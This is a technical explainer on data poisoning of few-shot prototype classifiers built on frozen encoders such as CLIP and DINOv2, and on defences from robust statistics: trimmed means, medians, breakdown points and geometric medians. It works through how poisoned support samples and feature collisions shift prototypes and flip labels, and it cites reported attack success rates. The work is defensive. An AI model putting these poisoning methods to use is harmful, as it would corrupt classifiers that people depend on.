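# Trimmed-mean and median prototypes as a defence against poisoned examples

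## Class prototypes and how a poisoned example moves them

A prototype-based classifier represents each class by a single vector, the prototype, and gives a new image or text the label of the nearest prototype. Whoever sets up the classifier supplies a few labelled examples of each class, often five or ten, and the software combines them into that class's prototype. The approach belongs to few-shot classification, the branch of machine learning for tasks with very little labelled data, such as recognising a rare skin disease.

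In a data poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with some of the labelled examples before the classifier goes into use, which later changes its answers on inputs that nobody has touched. Few-shot classifiers are vulnerable because they have so few examples of each class. With five examples per class, one bad example is a fifth of the evidence. One family of defences borrows from robust statistics, the study of estimates that stay accurate when some of the data is bad. These defences replace the plain average of a class's examples with a median or a trimmed mean. A trimmed mean drops the smallest and largest values and averages the rest. How much this helps depends on how a poisoned example affects a plain average.

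### Embeddings, support samples and prototypes

Comparing images pixel by pixel works badly because two photographs of the same dog can differ in nearly every pixel. A prototype classifier therefore starts with an encoder, a neural network that turns each input into a long vector of numbers, called its embedding, so that inputs with similar content have embeddings close together. Two examples are CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on a curated set of 142 million images. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) uses both encoders frozen, as most people do, meaning that their weights are left unchanged. Only the small set of labelled examples, called support samples, is specific to the task. A C-way K-shot task has C classes and K support samples for each class, so a 5-way 5-shot task has 25 support samples.

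The rule for turning support samples into a classifier comes from Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*. Write f(x) for the embedding of an input x. The prototype of class c is the mean of that class's support embeddings,

$$p_c = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} f(x_i^c),$$

and a test input x gets the label of the class for which the squared distance ‖f(x) − p_c‖² is smallest. Snell and colleagues trained their own encoder for the purpose, a small network of four convolutional blocks. On 5-way 5-shot tasks from miniImageNet, a benchmark of small photographs, they reached 68.2% accuracy, against 60.6% for the best earlier method in their comparison. Later users mostly skip that training and apply the same rule to a frozen encoder.

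The mean was chosen because it is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the support embeddings, which makes it a natural summary of a clean class. But because the distances are squared, a sample ten times as far away counts a hundred times as much in that total, and the mean shifts towards it.

Snell and colleagues also point out that the classifier is linear. When they expand the squared distance, the only quadratic term in f(x) is the same for every class, so it drops out of the comparison. The boundary between two classes is the flat surface halfway between their prototypes, perpendicular to the line that joins them. If an attacker moves one prototype, the whole surface shifts or tilts for every test input.

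### How far one sample moves a mean

An attacker who can replace one of the K support embeddings of a class can move the prototype to any point v. The prototype is the mean of the K embeddings, so it equals v exactly when they add up to K times v. The attacker can do this by setting the replaced embedding to K times v minus the sum of the other K − 1.

Suppose K = 5, four clean embeddings are at (1, 0), and the attacker wants to move the prototype to v = (0, 1). The five embeddings must then sum to 5v = (0, 5). The clean ones sum to (4, 0), so the poisoned one must be (0, 5) − (4, 0) = (−4, 5). This moves the prototype to v even though four of the five samples are still at (1, 0). One poisoned sample would be enough however far away v was. In robust statistics terms, the mean has a breakdown point of one sample in K, the lowest an estimate can have.

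The poison in this example is easy to spot, about seven units from a cluster of four identical points. The attacker may also be unable to produce it, because they have to find an edited image that the encoder maps to (−4, 5). Many systems rescale every embedding to length one, which rules that point out, or use a distance that ignores length. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (Lai, Xue and colleagues, 2025) by default uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors and always lies between 0 and 2.

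When embeddings are rescaled to unit length, every support sample lies on a sphere of radius one, so no two are more than 2 apart. Replacing T of a class's K samples therefore moves their mean by at most 2T/K, which is 0.4 for one sample in five and 0.2 for one in ten. Without rescaling, the shift has no limit. A shift within the 2T/K limit can still change labels, because test inputs often lie closer than that to a boundary.

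### Pushing the true class away, pulling a rival in

An attacker who wants a particular test input misclassified can move the true class's prototype away from that input or move another class's prototype towards it. The simplest way to do the second is to place one of the other class's samples at the same point in embedding space as the test input.

In a small example with unit-length vectors, all five samples of class A have the embedding (1, 0) and all five of class B have (0, 1). A test input from class A has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Its squared distance is 0.40 to A's prototype and 0.80 to B's, so it is classified correctly by a margin of 0.40.

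- The attacker replaces one A sample with (−0.8, −0.6), the point exactly opposite the test input. A's prototype moves to (0.64, −0.12), and its squared distance to the test input grows from 0.40 to 0.544.
- The attacker replaces one B sample with (0.8, 0.6), a copy of the test input's embedding. B's prototype moves to (0.16, 0.92), and its squared distance falls from 0.80 to 0.512.

Neither replacement alone flips the label. Together they change it to B, 0.512 against 0.544, although eight of the ten support samples are untouched and each prototype has moved by less than 0.4.

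Against a mean, an attacker can do better than placing the sample on top of the test input. A rival sample at roughly (0.97, −0.24), well past the test input as seen from class B, brings B's squared distance down to 0.39 and flips the label on its own. Overshooting helps because the mean moves only part of the way towards an added sample. A copy of the test input still has a practical advantage, because the attacker knows that a real input with that embedding exists.

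*Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) describes how to make such a copy. The method, feature collision, starts with a harmless image of the rival class and alters it slightly so that its embedding nearly matches the target's. It does this by minimising the distance between the two embeddings plus a penalty for straying from the original pixels. The result still looks like the rival class to a person, so an honest annotator gives it the rival's label. The attacker therefore needs no control over the labelling, and checking the labels by eye does not reveal the attack.

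Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a frozen InceptionV3 encoder, training a new last layer to distinguish dogs from fish. They ran 1,099 trials, each with a different target and a single poisoned image added to 1,800 clean ones. The attack succeeded in every trial, and overall test accuracy fell by only 0.2 points on average. The perfect score should be discounted somewhat because, as the paper explains, the last layer had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 examples. It could therefore classify every training image correctly, including the poison, and it gave the nearby target the same class as the poison. A mean cannot fit individual examples this way. One collision in a class of 900 would move the prototype about a nine-hundredth of the way to the target, while one in a class of five would move it a fifth of the way.

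The ease of producing a collision against a frozen encoder does carry over to prototypes. When Shafahi and colleagues retrained a whole network on the poisoned data, its early layers changed until the poison was back among its own class. The attack then needed about 50 poisoned images and some further tricks to reach success rates of up to 60%. A frozen encoder cannot correct itself this way. The attacker does have to know which encoder is used. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes feature collision as reliable against a known network but weak against unknown ones, and tries to fix that weakness.

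### Attacks on support sets in practice

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022) report the best-documented early experiment on few-shot learners in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*. They attacked Simple CNAPs, which has a prototype-style classifier on top of an encoder that adjusts to each new task. They poisoned 20% of the support images across all classes and kept each change within about 5% of the pixel range, too little for a person to notice. They optimised the poisoned images jointly to do as much harm as possible on one batch of test inputs, then measured accuracy on test inputs not used in the optimisation. For comparison, they ran a "swap" attack, which needs less computation. It takes images altered one by one to fool the finished classifier and puts them in the support set.

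| Data set | Clean accuracy | After joint attack | After swap attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 78.5% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| ImageNet (2012) | 52.2% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
| MNIST digits | 90.3% | 68.9% | 85.8% |

These numbers hold for an attacker with full access to the system under attack. When Oldewage and colleagues moved the poisoned images to a version of the system with a slightly different encoder, most of the effect disappeared. With half the support set poisoned and larger changes to the pixels, the attack cut accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 54.5% to 3.6% on the encoder it was built for, but only from 40.1% to 28.9% on the other. A variant meant to improve transfer, with a fifth of the support set poisoned, lowered the second encoder's accuracy by barely three points.

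That offers little reassurance, because the owners of the 2022 systems could keep their encoders private, whereas anyone can download CLIP or DINOv2. An attacker who guesses the right encoder is back in the full-access case. However, Simple CNAPs computes part of its encoder from the support set, so the joint attack could alter the encoder as well as the prototypes, which is impossible when the encoder is frozen. The drop to 7% on aircraft is therefore a poor estimate of what the same budget would do to a plain prototype classifier on CLIP.

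Wang and colleagues tested something closer to that case. They attacked mean prototypes on CLIP and DINOv2, optimising images in the true class to lie far from the test input and using feature collisions to bring images in rival classes close to it. They did not require the altered images to look natural. Accuracy under these attacks was lower than the accuracy that their own method, which trims distances before averaging, guarantees against any attack of the same size.

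*On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* (2025) studies linear classifiers, the family that includes the prototype rule. The attacker wants one chosen test point misclassified and does not know the victim's training procedure. Average robustness in the paper's experiments was as low as 3%. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, though the paper deals with training sets too large to check by hand rather than five samples per class.

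*From Theory to Practice* (2025) studies language models that classify health-related social media posts from a few examples in the prompt, and reports that altered examples changed 67% of the predictions. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that is close to guessing will change its answers for almost any reason. The model was right on only 33% of posts before the attack, about what guessing among three sentiment classes would give, and on 37% after it.

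### Budgets, and what it takes to prove a defence

Anyone who claims that a defence works has to state how much the attacker may change. The usual measure is the poisoning budget T, the number of support samples the attacker may replace. In what Wang and colleagues call a Group Attack, T is a total budget that covers all classes. In their Individual Attack, T is a per-class budget, so the attacker may replace T samples in every class. In a 5-way 5-shot task with T = 2, the attacker may replace 2 of the 25 support samples under the total budget and 10 under the per-class budget. Lai and colleagues use the total budget.

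A guarantee under the per-class budget also holds under the total budget, because an attacker who replaces at most T samples overall also replaces at most T in each class. The per-class budget allows C times T replacements, but the gap between the two budgets is smaller than that number suggests. To flip the label of a given test input, the attacker needs only one rival class to overtake the true class, so only the replacements in those two classes, at most 2T, can help.

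In both versions, Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every clean support sample, the classification rule and its settings, and the encoder's weights. The attacker can change the content and labels of the chosen samples in any way that leaves each class with K samples, a reasonable restriction because the user decides how many to collect. The attacker cannot change the encoder.

There are two kinds of defence against such an attacker. An empirical defence has held up against the attacks tried on it so far. *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering* (2020) describes one. The attacker replaces the whole support set of one class with images that look right and are consistent with one another, but cause the classifier to misclassify most genuine members of the class. The defence tries to detect such sets by filtering the images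 and checking how similar they remain to one another. This may well catch the attack it was designed for, but it offers no assurance against an attacker who knows about the filter and optimises around it. Wang and colleagues note that such adaptive attacks have broken empirical defences before.

A certified defence comes with a proof that the predicted label for a given test input stays the same for every possible choice of T replaced samples. The largest T for which this holds is the certified poisoning size of that prediction. It varies between test inputs, since an input deep inside its class tolerates more tampering than one near a boundary. The proof covers only the stability of the label, which may still be wrong. Wang and colleagues and Lai and colleagues therefore both report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified poisoning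 size is at least T. This is a lower bound on the classifier's accuracy under any attack that replaces up to T samples. Measuring accuracy under one particular attack gives only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a better attack may exist.

By this standard, the plain mean with unconstrained embeddings has a certified poisoning size of zero for every test input, because one sample can move the true class's prototype any distance. Unit-length embeddings do slightly better because they limit each prototype's movement to 2T/K. Under a per-class budget, a label is therefore safe whenever every rival prototype is more than 4T/K farther from the test input than the true one. With K = 5 and T = 1, the required gap is 0.8. In the example with classes A and B, the distances (not squared) before the attack were 0.63 and 0.89. That gap of 0.26 looked comfortable but is too small for this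 guarantee.

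## Breakdown point and worst-case bias of the mean, the trimmed mean and the median

The mean is easy to move because it gives every value the same weight, however extreme. A median or a trimmed mean gives the most extreme values no weight. The amount of protection this provides is easiest to work out for single numbers instead of vectors. In a prototype classifier, the numbers might be the first coordinate of each support embedding in a class, or the distances from a test input to each of those embeddings.

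The trimmed mean of K numbers is the average of the K − 2m that remain after discarding the m smallest and the m largest. When the trim count m is 0, the result is the plain mean. When m is as large as possible without discarding every value, one value remains if K is odd and two if K is even, and the result is the median. Choosing between the three estimators therefore means choosing m.

For the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean, the median and the trimmed mean with m = 1 all equal 3. If an attacker replaces the 5 with 1,000, the mean rises to 202 and the other two stay at 3. If the attacker also replaces the 4 with 1,000, the trimmed mean becomes the average of 2, 3 and 1,000, which is 335, while the median is still 3.

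### The breakdown point and its history

The idea of counting how many bad values an estimate can withstand goes back to J. L. Hodges, who wrote in 1967 about the "tolerance of extreme values" of several estimators. Frank Hampel introduced the term breakdown point a year later, in his doctoral thesis at Berkeley. His recollections are part of a published debate about the concept. In *Breakdown and groups*, Davies and Gather (2005) asked what the breakdown point depends on. Hampel (2005), He (2005), Oja (2005) and Rousseeuw (2005) each replied in a *Discussion of "Breakdown and groups" by P. L. Davies and U. Gather*.

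Hampel credits Hodges with inspiring the breakdown point but considers Hodges's concept much more limited than his own. In his thesis, Hampel studied how estimates respond to very small amounts of contamination and wanted to know how far such calculations could be extended. The breakdown point was the limit, the share of contamination at which the estimate can become arbitrarily large. He defined it for infinitely large samples, using a measure of contamination that covers both small errors in every value and large errors in a few. Under this definition, the mean has a breakdown point of 0 and the median 1/2.

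Those figures are not much help to someone with five support samples. David Donoho and Peter Huber published a simpler version for finite samples in *The Notion of Breakdown Point* (1983), and it fits data poisoning almost exactly, because it counts replaced values. Let x be the K clean values and t(x) the estimate computed from them. Let b(T) be the furthest the estimate can move when someone replaces any T of the values with anything at all:

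$$b(T) = \sup_{x'} \, |t(x') - t(x)|,$$

where x′ runs over every sample that differs from x in at most T places. This quantity is the worst-case bias. The breakdown point is the smallest share of replacements for which it has no limit:

$$\varepsilon^* = \frac{1}{K}\,\min\{T : b(T) = \infty\}.$$

Some authors instead report the largest share of replacements that leaves b(T) finite, including Park, Kim and Wang (2019) in *Investigation of finite-sample properties of robust location and scale estimators* and Loh (2023) in the lecture slides *Robust statistics*. This value is always 1/K lower than the one from Donoho and Huber's definition. A median of three values has a breakdown point of 2/3 on Donoho and Huber's definition and 1/3 on the other, although both mean that the median withstands one replacement and fails at two. With samples this small, it is safer to quote the number of replacements.

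### How many replacements each estimator tolerates

The mean tolerates none, since one replaced value can take it anywhere, so its breakdown point is 1/K.

For a trimmed mean, suppose the attacker replaces at most m values. Among the m + 1 smallest values in the new sample, at least one must be clean, so every value that remains after trimming is at least as large as the smallest clean value. By the same reasoning, no remaining value exceeds the largest clean one. The trimmed mean therefore stays within the range of the clean data. With m + 1 replacements, the attacker can move the trimmed mean arbitrarily far by setting all m + 1 to the same enormous number, because trimming discards only m of them and the last one enters the average. The breakdown point is therefore (m + 1)/K.

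The median is the trimmed mean with the largest possible m, so it tolerates (K − 1)/2 replacements when K is odd and K/2 − 1 when K is even. The table gives the number of replacements each estimator tolerates, with a dash where there are too few values to trim.

| K | Mean | Trimmed mean, m = 1 | Trimmed mean, m = 2 | Median | Breakdown point of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 1/1 |
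| 2 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3/5 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5/10 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 7 | 8/15 |

With one or two support samples per class, none of these estimators offers any protection. If K = 1, as in one-shot classification, an attacker who replaces one sample has replaced all the evidence for that class. If K = 2, the median equals the mean, and trimming one value from each end leaves nothing. A single replacement is therefore enough in both cases, even though the breakdown points in the last column, 1/1 and 1/2, look high.

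With an even number of samples, the median tolerates no more poisoned samples than it does with one fewer. It tolerates two with five or six samples, and three with seven.

### Why no estimator survives the loss of half the sample

No translation-equivariant estimator can do better than the median. An estimator is translation equivariant if adding a constant c to every value adds c to the estimate, as is true of means, medians and trimmed means.

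Davies and Gather illustrate the problem with the six values 1.5, 1.8, 1.3, 1.5 + λ, 1.8 + λ and 1.3 + λ, where λ is large. The last three values are the first three shifted by λ. An attacker could have added either the three high values or the three low ones, and we cannot tell which from the sample alone.

Oja turns this into a one-line proof. Start with an even number of clean values, K = 2k. Build a sample A by adding c to the first k values, and a sample B by subtracting c from the last k. Every value in A is then exactly c larger than the corresponding value in B, so translation equivariance requires

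$$t(A) - t(B) = c.$$

An attacker can turn the clean sample into either A or B by replacing k values. The two estimates are c apart, so at least one of them is c/2 or more from the original estimate. The attacker can make c as large as they like, so replacing half the sample is enough to move the estimate arbitrarily far. When K is odd, the same argument works with (K + 1)/2 replacements. The median tolerates any smaller number of replacements, so it attains this bound. Rousseeuw traces the finite-sample bound to a paper that Donoho wrote as a student in 1982.

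Other estimators match the median's breakdown point of 1/2. *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* (Huber, 1984) proves this for a family of estimators that minimise a sum of penalties, one for each value, and limit the influence of any single value. None of them can have a higher breakdown point, because the argument about A and B applies to them too.

Davies and Gather themselves question how much the proof explains. If one of the shifted values is 1.51 + λ instead of 1.5 + λ, the two halves are no longer exact copies, and it is easy to devise a translation-equivariant estimator that picks out the correct half of this sample. The median still fails on it, and the proof does not explain why. Rousseeuw answers that the breakdown point concerns the worst case, so one sample on which every estimator fails is enough. He adds that moving each value by at most δ moves the median by at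 most δ, so the median must also fail on near copies. His answer is right for data poisoning, because the attacker chooses the replacements and can make the copies exact.

Equivariance is an essential condition. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) points out that an "estimator" that always returns 0 never breaks down. The paper's less trivial example is an estimator whose output is cut off at −K and K. By the letter of the definition it never breaks down, although its answers can still be useless. The paper advises keeping to the spirit of the definition, in which breakdown means that an estimate has become totally uninformative.

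When prototypes are built from unit-length embeddings, every coordinate lies between −1 and 1. No estimate of a coordinate can then become infinitely large, so even the plain mean never breaks down under the definition above. Oja makes a related point about values that cannot be negative, such as distances. If an attacker has replaced all but one of K such values and the mean is now t, the remaining clean value is at most K times t, so the mean still carries a little information about it. If an estimate is considered broken only once it carries no such information, the mean has a breakdown point of 1. The mean is still not safe, because a small shift can change a label, so a defender needs to know b(T) itself.

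### How far a trimmed mean can move before it breaks

For a trimmed mean, b(T) has an exact formula. If the clean values in increasing order are d₁ to d_K, and the attacker can replace T of them, with T ≤ m, the attacker raises the estimate most by replacing the T smallest with enormous values.

Because T is at most m, discarding the m largest values removes all T enormous values and the m − T largest clean ones. Trimming also discards the m smallest values that remain. The attack had already removed the T smallest clean values, so the average now excludes the m + T smallest clean values. The estimate was the average of d₍m+1₎ to d₍K−m₎ before the attack and is the average of d₍m+T+1₎ to d₍K−m+T₎ afterwards, so the averaging window has moved T places up the sorted list.

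The upward bias is the difference between these two averages. Most of the terms cancel when the windows overlap, and what remains is

$$b_{\text{up}}(T) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{T} d_{K-m+i} \;-\; \sum_{i=1}^{T} d_{m+i}}{K-2m}.$$

No other choice of replacements produces a larger upward bias. The new sample contains all but T of the clean values, so at least i of the i + T smallest clean values remain, and the i-th smallest value in the new sample cannot exceed d₍i+T₎. The attack just described reaches this bound at every position in the window. The downward bias follows in the same way with the window moved T places down, and b(T) is the larger of the two biases.

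With the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and m = T = 1, the formula gives (5 − 2)/3 = 1. If an attacker replaces the 1 with 1,000, the sorted sample becomes 2, 3, 4, 5, 1,000, and trimming leaves 3, 4 and 5. The estimate moves from 3 to 4, as much because the attacker removed a low value as because they added a high one. In the earlier example, the attacker replaced the 5, which trimming would have discarded anyway, so the estimate did not move.

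The formula is simplest for the median of an odd number of values, where the window holds a single value. T replacements can move the median up to T places in either direction along the sorted list, which agrees with the range that Oja gives. With the most replacements it can tolerate, the median can therefore reach the most extreme clean value. For example, two replacements in the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 can move the median from 3 to 5, which is at the edge of the class instead of its centre, even though the median has not broken down.

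The size of the bias depends on how spread out the clean values are, which the breakdown point does not measure. Loh calls the breakdown point a "very rough notion" because it has nothing to do with the distribution of the data. The next table compares the largest shift that replacing one value can cause in each of three samples of five values. All values, including the attacker's, must lie between 0 and 10, which keeps the mean's shift finite.

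| Clean values | Mean | Trimmed mean, m = 1 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 | 1.04 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10, 10 | 2.00 | 3.33 | 10.00 |

When the clean values are close together, trimming cuts the damage to about a tenth. In the bottom row the order is reversed. Replacing one of the three zeros makes the middle value 10, so the median crosses the entire range, although in theory it tolerates two replacements. The mean moves least, because one bounded value can shift it by at most a fifth of the range. Real classes can look like this if, for example, three of the photographs show an animal from the front and two from the side, and a coordinate of the embedding responds to the difference.

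Without the limits of 0 and 10, the mean in the bottom row could move arbitrarily far, while the trimmed mean and the median would move no further than before. The trimmed mean would then be the best of the three. Trimming and medians thus protect a class to the extent that its clean samples lie close together, and much of that protection comes from an encoder that maps similar inputs to nearby points.

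For typical rather than hand-picked data, the formula can be applied to ten clean values drawn from a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation 1. Replacing one value with a poisoned sample can raise the median by 0.25 on average, replacing two by 0.52, three by 0.83 and four by 1.27. The mean of ten clean samples typically misses the true centre by about 0.32 through chance alone. Four poisoned samples in ten can therefore move the median by about four times that sampling error, even though the median has not broken down.

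The shift is nearly proportional to the number of poisoned samples for one or two, then grows faster. This fits Hampel's rule of thumb that linear extrapolation from tiny amounts of contamination is very accurate up to about a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable slightly beyond half of it. With ten samples, half the breakdown point is 2.5 replacements. With five samples, a quarter of the breakdown point is less than one replacement, so the rule is of little use and the exact formula is better.

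### What robustness costs on clean data

Discarding values can make an estimate less precise when nobody has tampered with the data. Statisticians measure this effect with efficiency, the variance of the mean divided by the variance of the alternative estimator, for clean samples of the same size. On Gaussian data the mean has the lowest variance of the estimators compared here, so its efficiency is 1 and the others have lower values.

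In very large Gaussian samples, the median's efficiency relative to the mean is 2/π, about 0.64. For small samples, Park and colleagues estimated it by simulating ten million samples of each size, and found 0.743 for three values, 0.697 for five, 0.723 for ten and 0.656 for fifteen. The median of five labelled examples per class is therefore about as noisy as the mean of 3.5 examples.

The median's efficiency does not fall smoothly as the number of values grows, because the median of an even number of values averages the middle two. With six values, the efficiency is 0.776. Adding a sixth example to five does not increase the number of replacements the median tolerates, but it makes the estimate noticeably less noisy, equivalent to a mean of 4.7 values instead of 3.5.

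A trimmed mean with a moderate m loses less efficiency than the median. With five values and m = 1, its efficiency is 0.88, calculated from the standard variances and covariances of sorted Gaussian values. The table below gives efficiencies for ten values, along with the average upward shift that one or two poisoned samples can cause, in standard deviations of the clean data.

| Trim count m (K = 10) | Replacements tolerated | Efficiency | Shift from one poisoned sample | Shift from two |
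|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (mean) | 0 | 1.00 | no limit | no limit |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.32 | no limit |
| 2 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| 4 (median) | 4 | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.52 |

Trimming the first value at each end gives the biggest gain. It lowers efficiency by 5% and limits the shift that a single replaced example can cause, which is otherwise unbounded, to about a third of a standard deviation. Further trimming lets the estimate tolerate more replacements but barely reduces the shift from a single one. Going from m = 2 to the median lowers that shift by about 0.03 and raises the ordinary sampling error by about the same amount, from 0.34 to 0.37. The m = 2 trimmed mean and the median therefore perform about equally when one example is poisoned, and the trimmed mean is better on clean data.

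Moderate trimming works better than either the mean or the median when the clean data is roughly Gaussian and the defender can put a low ceiling on the number of poisoned samples in a class. It is then sensible to set m, the number of values trimmed from each end, to that ceiling or slightly above it. If the ceiling is too low, the trimmed mean fails completely at m + 1 replacements, whereas the median would tolerate more. Moderate trimming requires at least five values per class (K ≥ 5), because with three or four the only trimmed mean is the median.

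Gaussian data also favours the mean. When the clean values include more extreme ones than a Gaussian would produce, the mean becomes noisier and its advantage over the median shrinks. For the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, the median has half the variance of the mean in large samples. A user would have to check whether the coordinates of a particular encoder's embeddings are closer to Gaussian or Laplace.

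Few-shot defences could in principle replace the trimmed mean with the Hodges–Lehmann estimate, which is the median of the averages of all pairs of values. In *On Some Robust Estimates of Location*, Bickel preferred it to the trimmed mean unless one knows the degree of contamination and the type of distribution very precisely, or the computation is prohibitive. One version pairs each value only with the others, and Park and colleagues put its efficiency at 0.94 for five values. A trimmed mean with m = 1 has an efficiency of 0.88, and both tolerate one replacement. But one replacement in the sample 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 can move this version of the Hodges–Lehmann estimate from 3 to 4.25, and the trimmed mean only from 3 to 4. With three values, this version tolerates no replacements, while the median tolerates one.

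He doubts that there is usually good reason to aim for the highest possible breakdown point, and thinks it has to be balanced against an estimator's other qualities. The figures for ten samples support him as long as the attacker controls one or two of them. With five samples per class there is less room for compromise, because the only options are m = 1 and the median. When one sample is poisoned, the median moves slightly less than the trimmed mean (0.50 standard deviations against 0.55 on average), but it is noisier on clean data. If an attacker could realistically poison two samples in the same class, the trimmed mean is no longer an option, and the median can still move by 1.16 standard deviations on average.

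## Median and trimmed prototypes built from coordinates or whole vectors

Finding a median requires sorting values, but embeddings are vectors, which have no natural order. "The median embedding" can therefore be defined in several ways, and the choice affects how far a poisoned sample can move a prototype and what a defender can prove about it.

### Coordinate-wise medians, trimmed means and the geometric median

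The simplest approach treats each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the samples' values in each coordinate, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean takes their trimmed mean. Both methods can discard different samples in different coordinates, so the result may combine the first coordinate of one image with the second coordinate of another.

The geometric median treats each embedding as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total distance to the K support embeddings h₁ to h_K of a class:

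$$p = \arg\min_{q} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \lVert h_i - q \rVert.$$

For single numbers this gives the ordinary median. The mean minimises squared distances instead.

No formula gives the geometric median directly. The usual method is Weiszfeld's iteration, which starts from some point p, often the mean, and repeatedly replaces it with a weighted average of the samples:

$$p \leftarrow \frac{\sum_i h_i / \lVert h_i - p\rVert}{\sum_i 1 / \lVert h_i - p\rVert}.$$

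A sample four times as far from p as another gets a quarter of the weight. In the earlier example with four clean embeddings at (1, 0) and a poisoned one at (−4, 5), the mean is (0, 1). From there, the iteration moves to (0.71, 0.29), then (0.92, 0.08), then (0.98, 0.02), and converges to (1, 0).

Liang, Rangrej and colleagues (2022), in *Few-shot Learning with Noisy Labels*, build prototypes this way and call them spatial medians. Their update is Weiszfeld's with a small constant added to each distance, which prevents division by zero when p lands on a sample. By their count, one step with five samples and 512 coordinates takes about 11,000 arithmetic operations, far fewer than encoding one image.

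### Three perpendicular samples

Suppose a class has the support embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Each coordinate has the values 1, 0 and 0, so the coordinate-wise median is the origin, (0, 0, 0). The origin lies outside the triangle that the samples form, 0.58 from its plane. It also has no direction, so its cosine distance to a test input is undefined. Straight-line distance doesn't help either, because every unit-length test input is 1 away from the origin.

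Trimming less does not solve the problem. With five unit vectors along different coordinate axes and m = 1, each coordinate has either one 1 and four 0s or five 0s, so the trimmed mean discards any 1 and leaves 0. Real embeddings are rarely perpendicular, but the median similarly sets a feature to its inactive value whenever that feature is active in only a minority of a class's images.

The geometric median of the three samples is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), the centre of the triangle and the same point as the mean. *Geometric median and robust estimation in Banach spaces* (Minsker, 2013) shows that under straight-line distance, the geometric median always lies in the convex hull of the samples, the smallest convex region that contains them. This rules out a prototype far from all the data, but the poisoned samples also help define that region.

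The coordinate-wise median also depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the same three samples can give (0.82, 0, 0.58), (−0.41, 0.71, 0.58) and (−0.41, −0.71, 0.58). The distances between them are unchanged, but their coordinate-wise median is now (−0.41, 0, 0.58), the midpoint between the second and third samples. In the original axes, that point is (0, 1/2, 1/2), whereas the median computed in those axes was the origin. A nearest-prototype classifier that uses the mean gives the same labels after any rotation, but one that uses coordinate-wise medians may not. The geometric median depends only on distances, so it rotates with the data.

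| Prototype | Replacements tolerated | When the axes rotate | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | fewer than half | may become a different point | one sort per coordinate |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | m | may become a different point | one sort per coordinate |
| Geometric median | fewer than half | rotates with the samples | repeated weighted averages |

The first two rows follow from the scalar breakdown point, because replacing one sample replaces one value in each coordinate.

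### How far poisoned samples can move a geometric median

Minsker's paper contains a bound on how far the geometric median can move. Each sample pulls the estimate towards itself with the same strength, however far away it is, and the estimate settles where the pulls balance. Suppose T of the K samples are poisoned and the clean ones all lie within a distance r of some centre. If the estimate were very far from that centre, the K − T clean samples would all pull in nearly the same direction, and T poisoned samples could not hold them off. With α = T/K, the balance is possible only within a distance of

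$$C_\alpha r, \qquad C_\alpha = \frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{1-2\alpha}}.$$

For five samples, this bound is 1.033r with one poisoned sample and 1.342r with two. It is finite whenever α is below one half, so the geometric median tolerates the same fraction of poisoned samples as the scalar median. A defender can take the clean geometric median as the centre, which makes r the distance from it to the furthest clean sample.

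The bound therefore allows one poisoned sample to move the prototype to about the edge of its class. To see how much of this an attacker can achieve, suppose five unit-length embeddings all have the same cosine similarity c to one another, so each lies at distance r = √(0.8(1 − c)) from their geometric median. If the attacker replaces one of them with a sample on the opposite side of the class, the geometric median moves by r/2.

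| Cosine similarity c | r | Shift of the geometric median in this attack | Minsker's limit | Largest shift of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.40 |

Rescaling embeddings to unit length limits how far the mean can shift, but it does not weaken this attack on the geometric median, because a poisoned sample's pull on the median depends only on the sample's direction. When the clean samples are loosely grouped, with c below 0.2, the geometric median can move further than the mean. Even at c = 0.8, Minsker's bound alone is not enough to prove that the geometric median is safer than the mean. If the embeddings are not rescaled, two poisoned samples in five can move the geometric median by 1.22r, close to Minsker's bound of 1.34r.

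### Why both medians weaken in high dimensions

If an attacker can shift each of d coordinates by δ, the whole vector can move by δ√d. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes this effect for Gaussian data with a share ε of corrupted samples. Each coordinate of the coordinate-wise median has an error of order ε, but the error of the whole vector can be of order ε√d. The geometric median's error can be just as large if the attacker puts all the outliers on the same side of the mean, and *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (2016) gives the same lower bound for it. Neither rule is close to the best possible error, which is of order ε in any number of dimensions.

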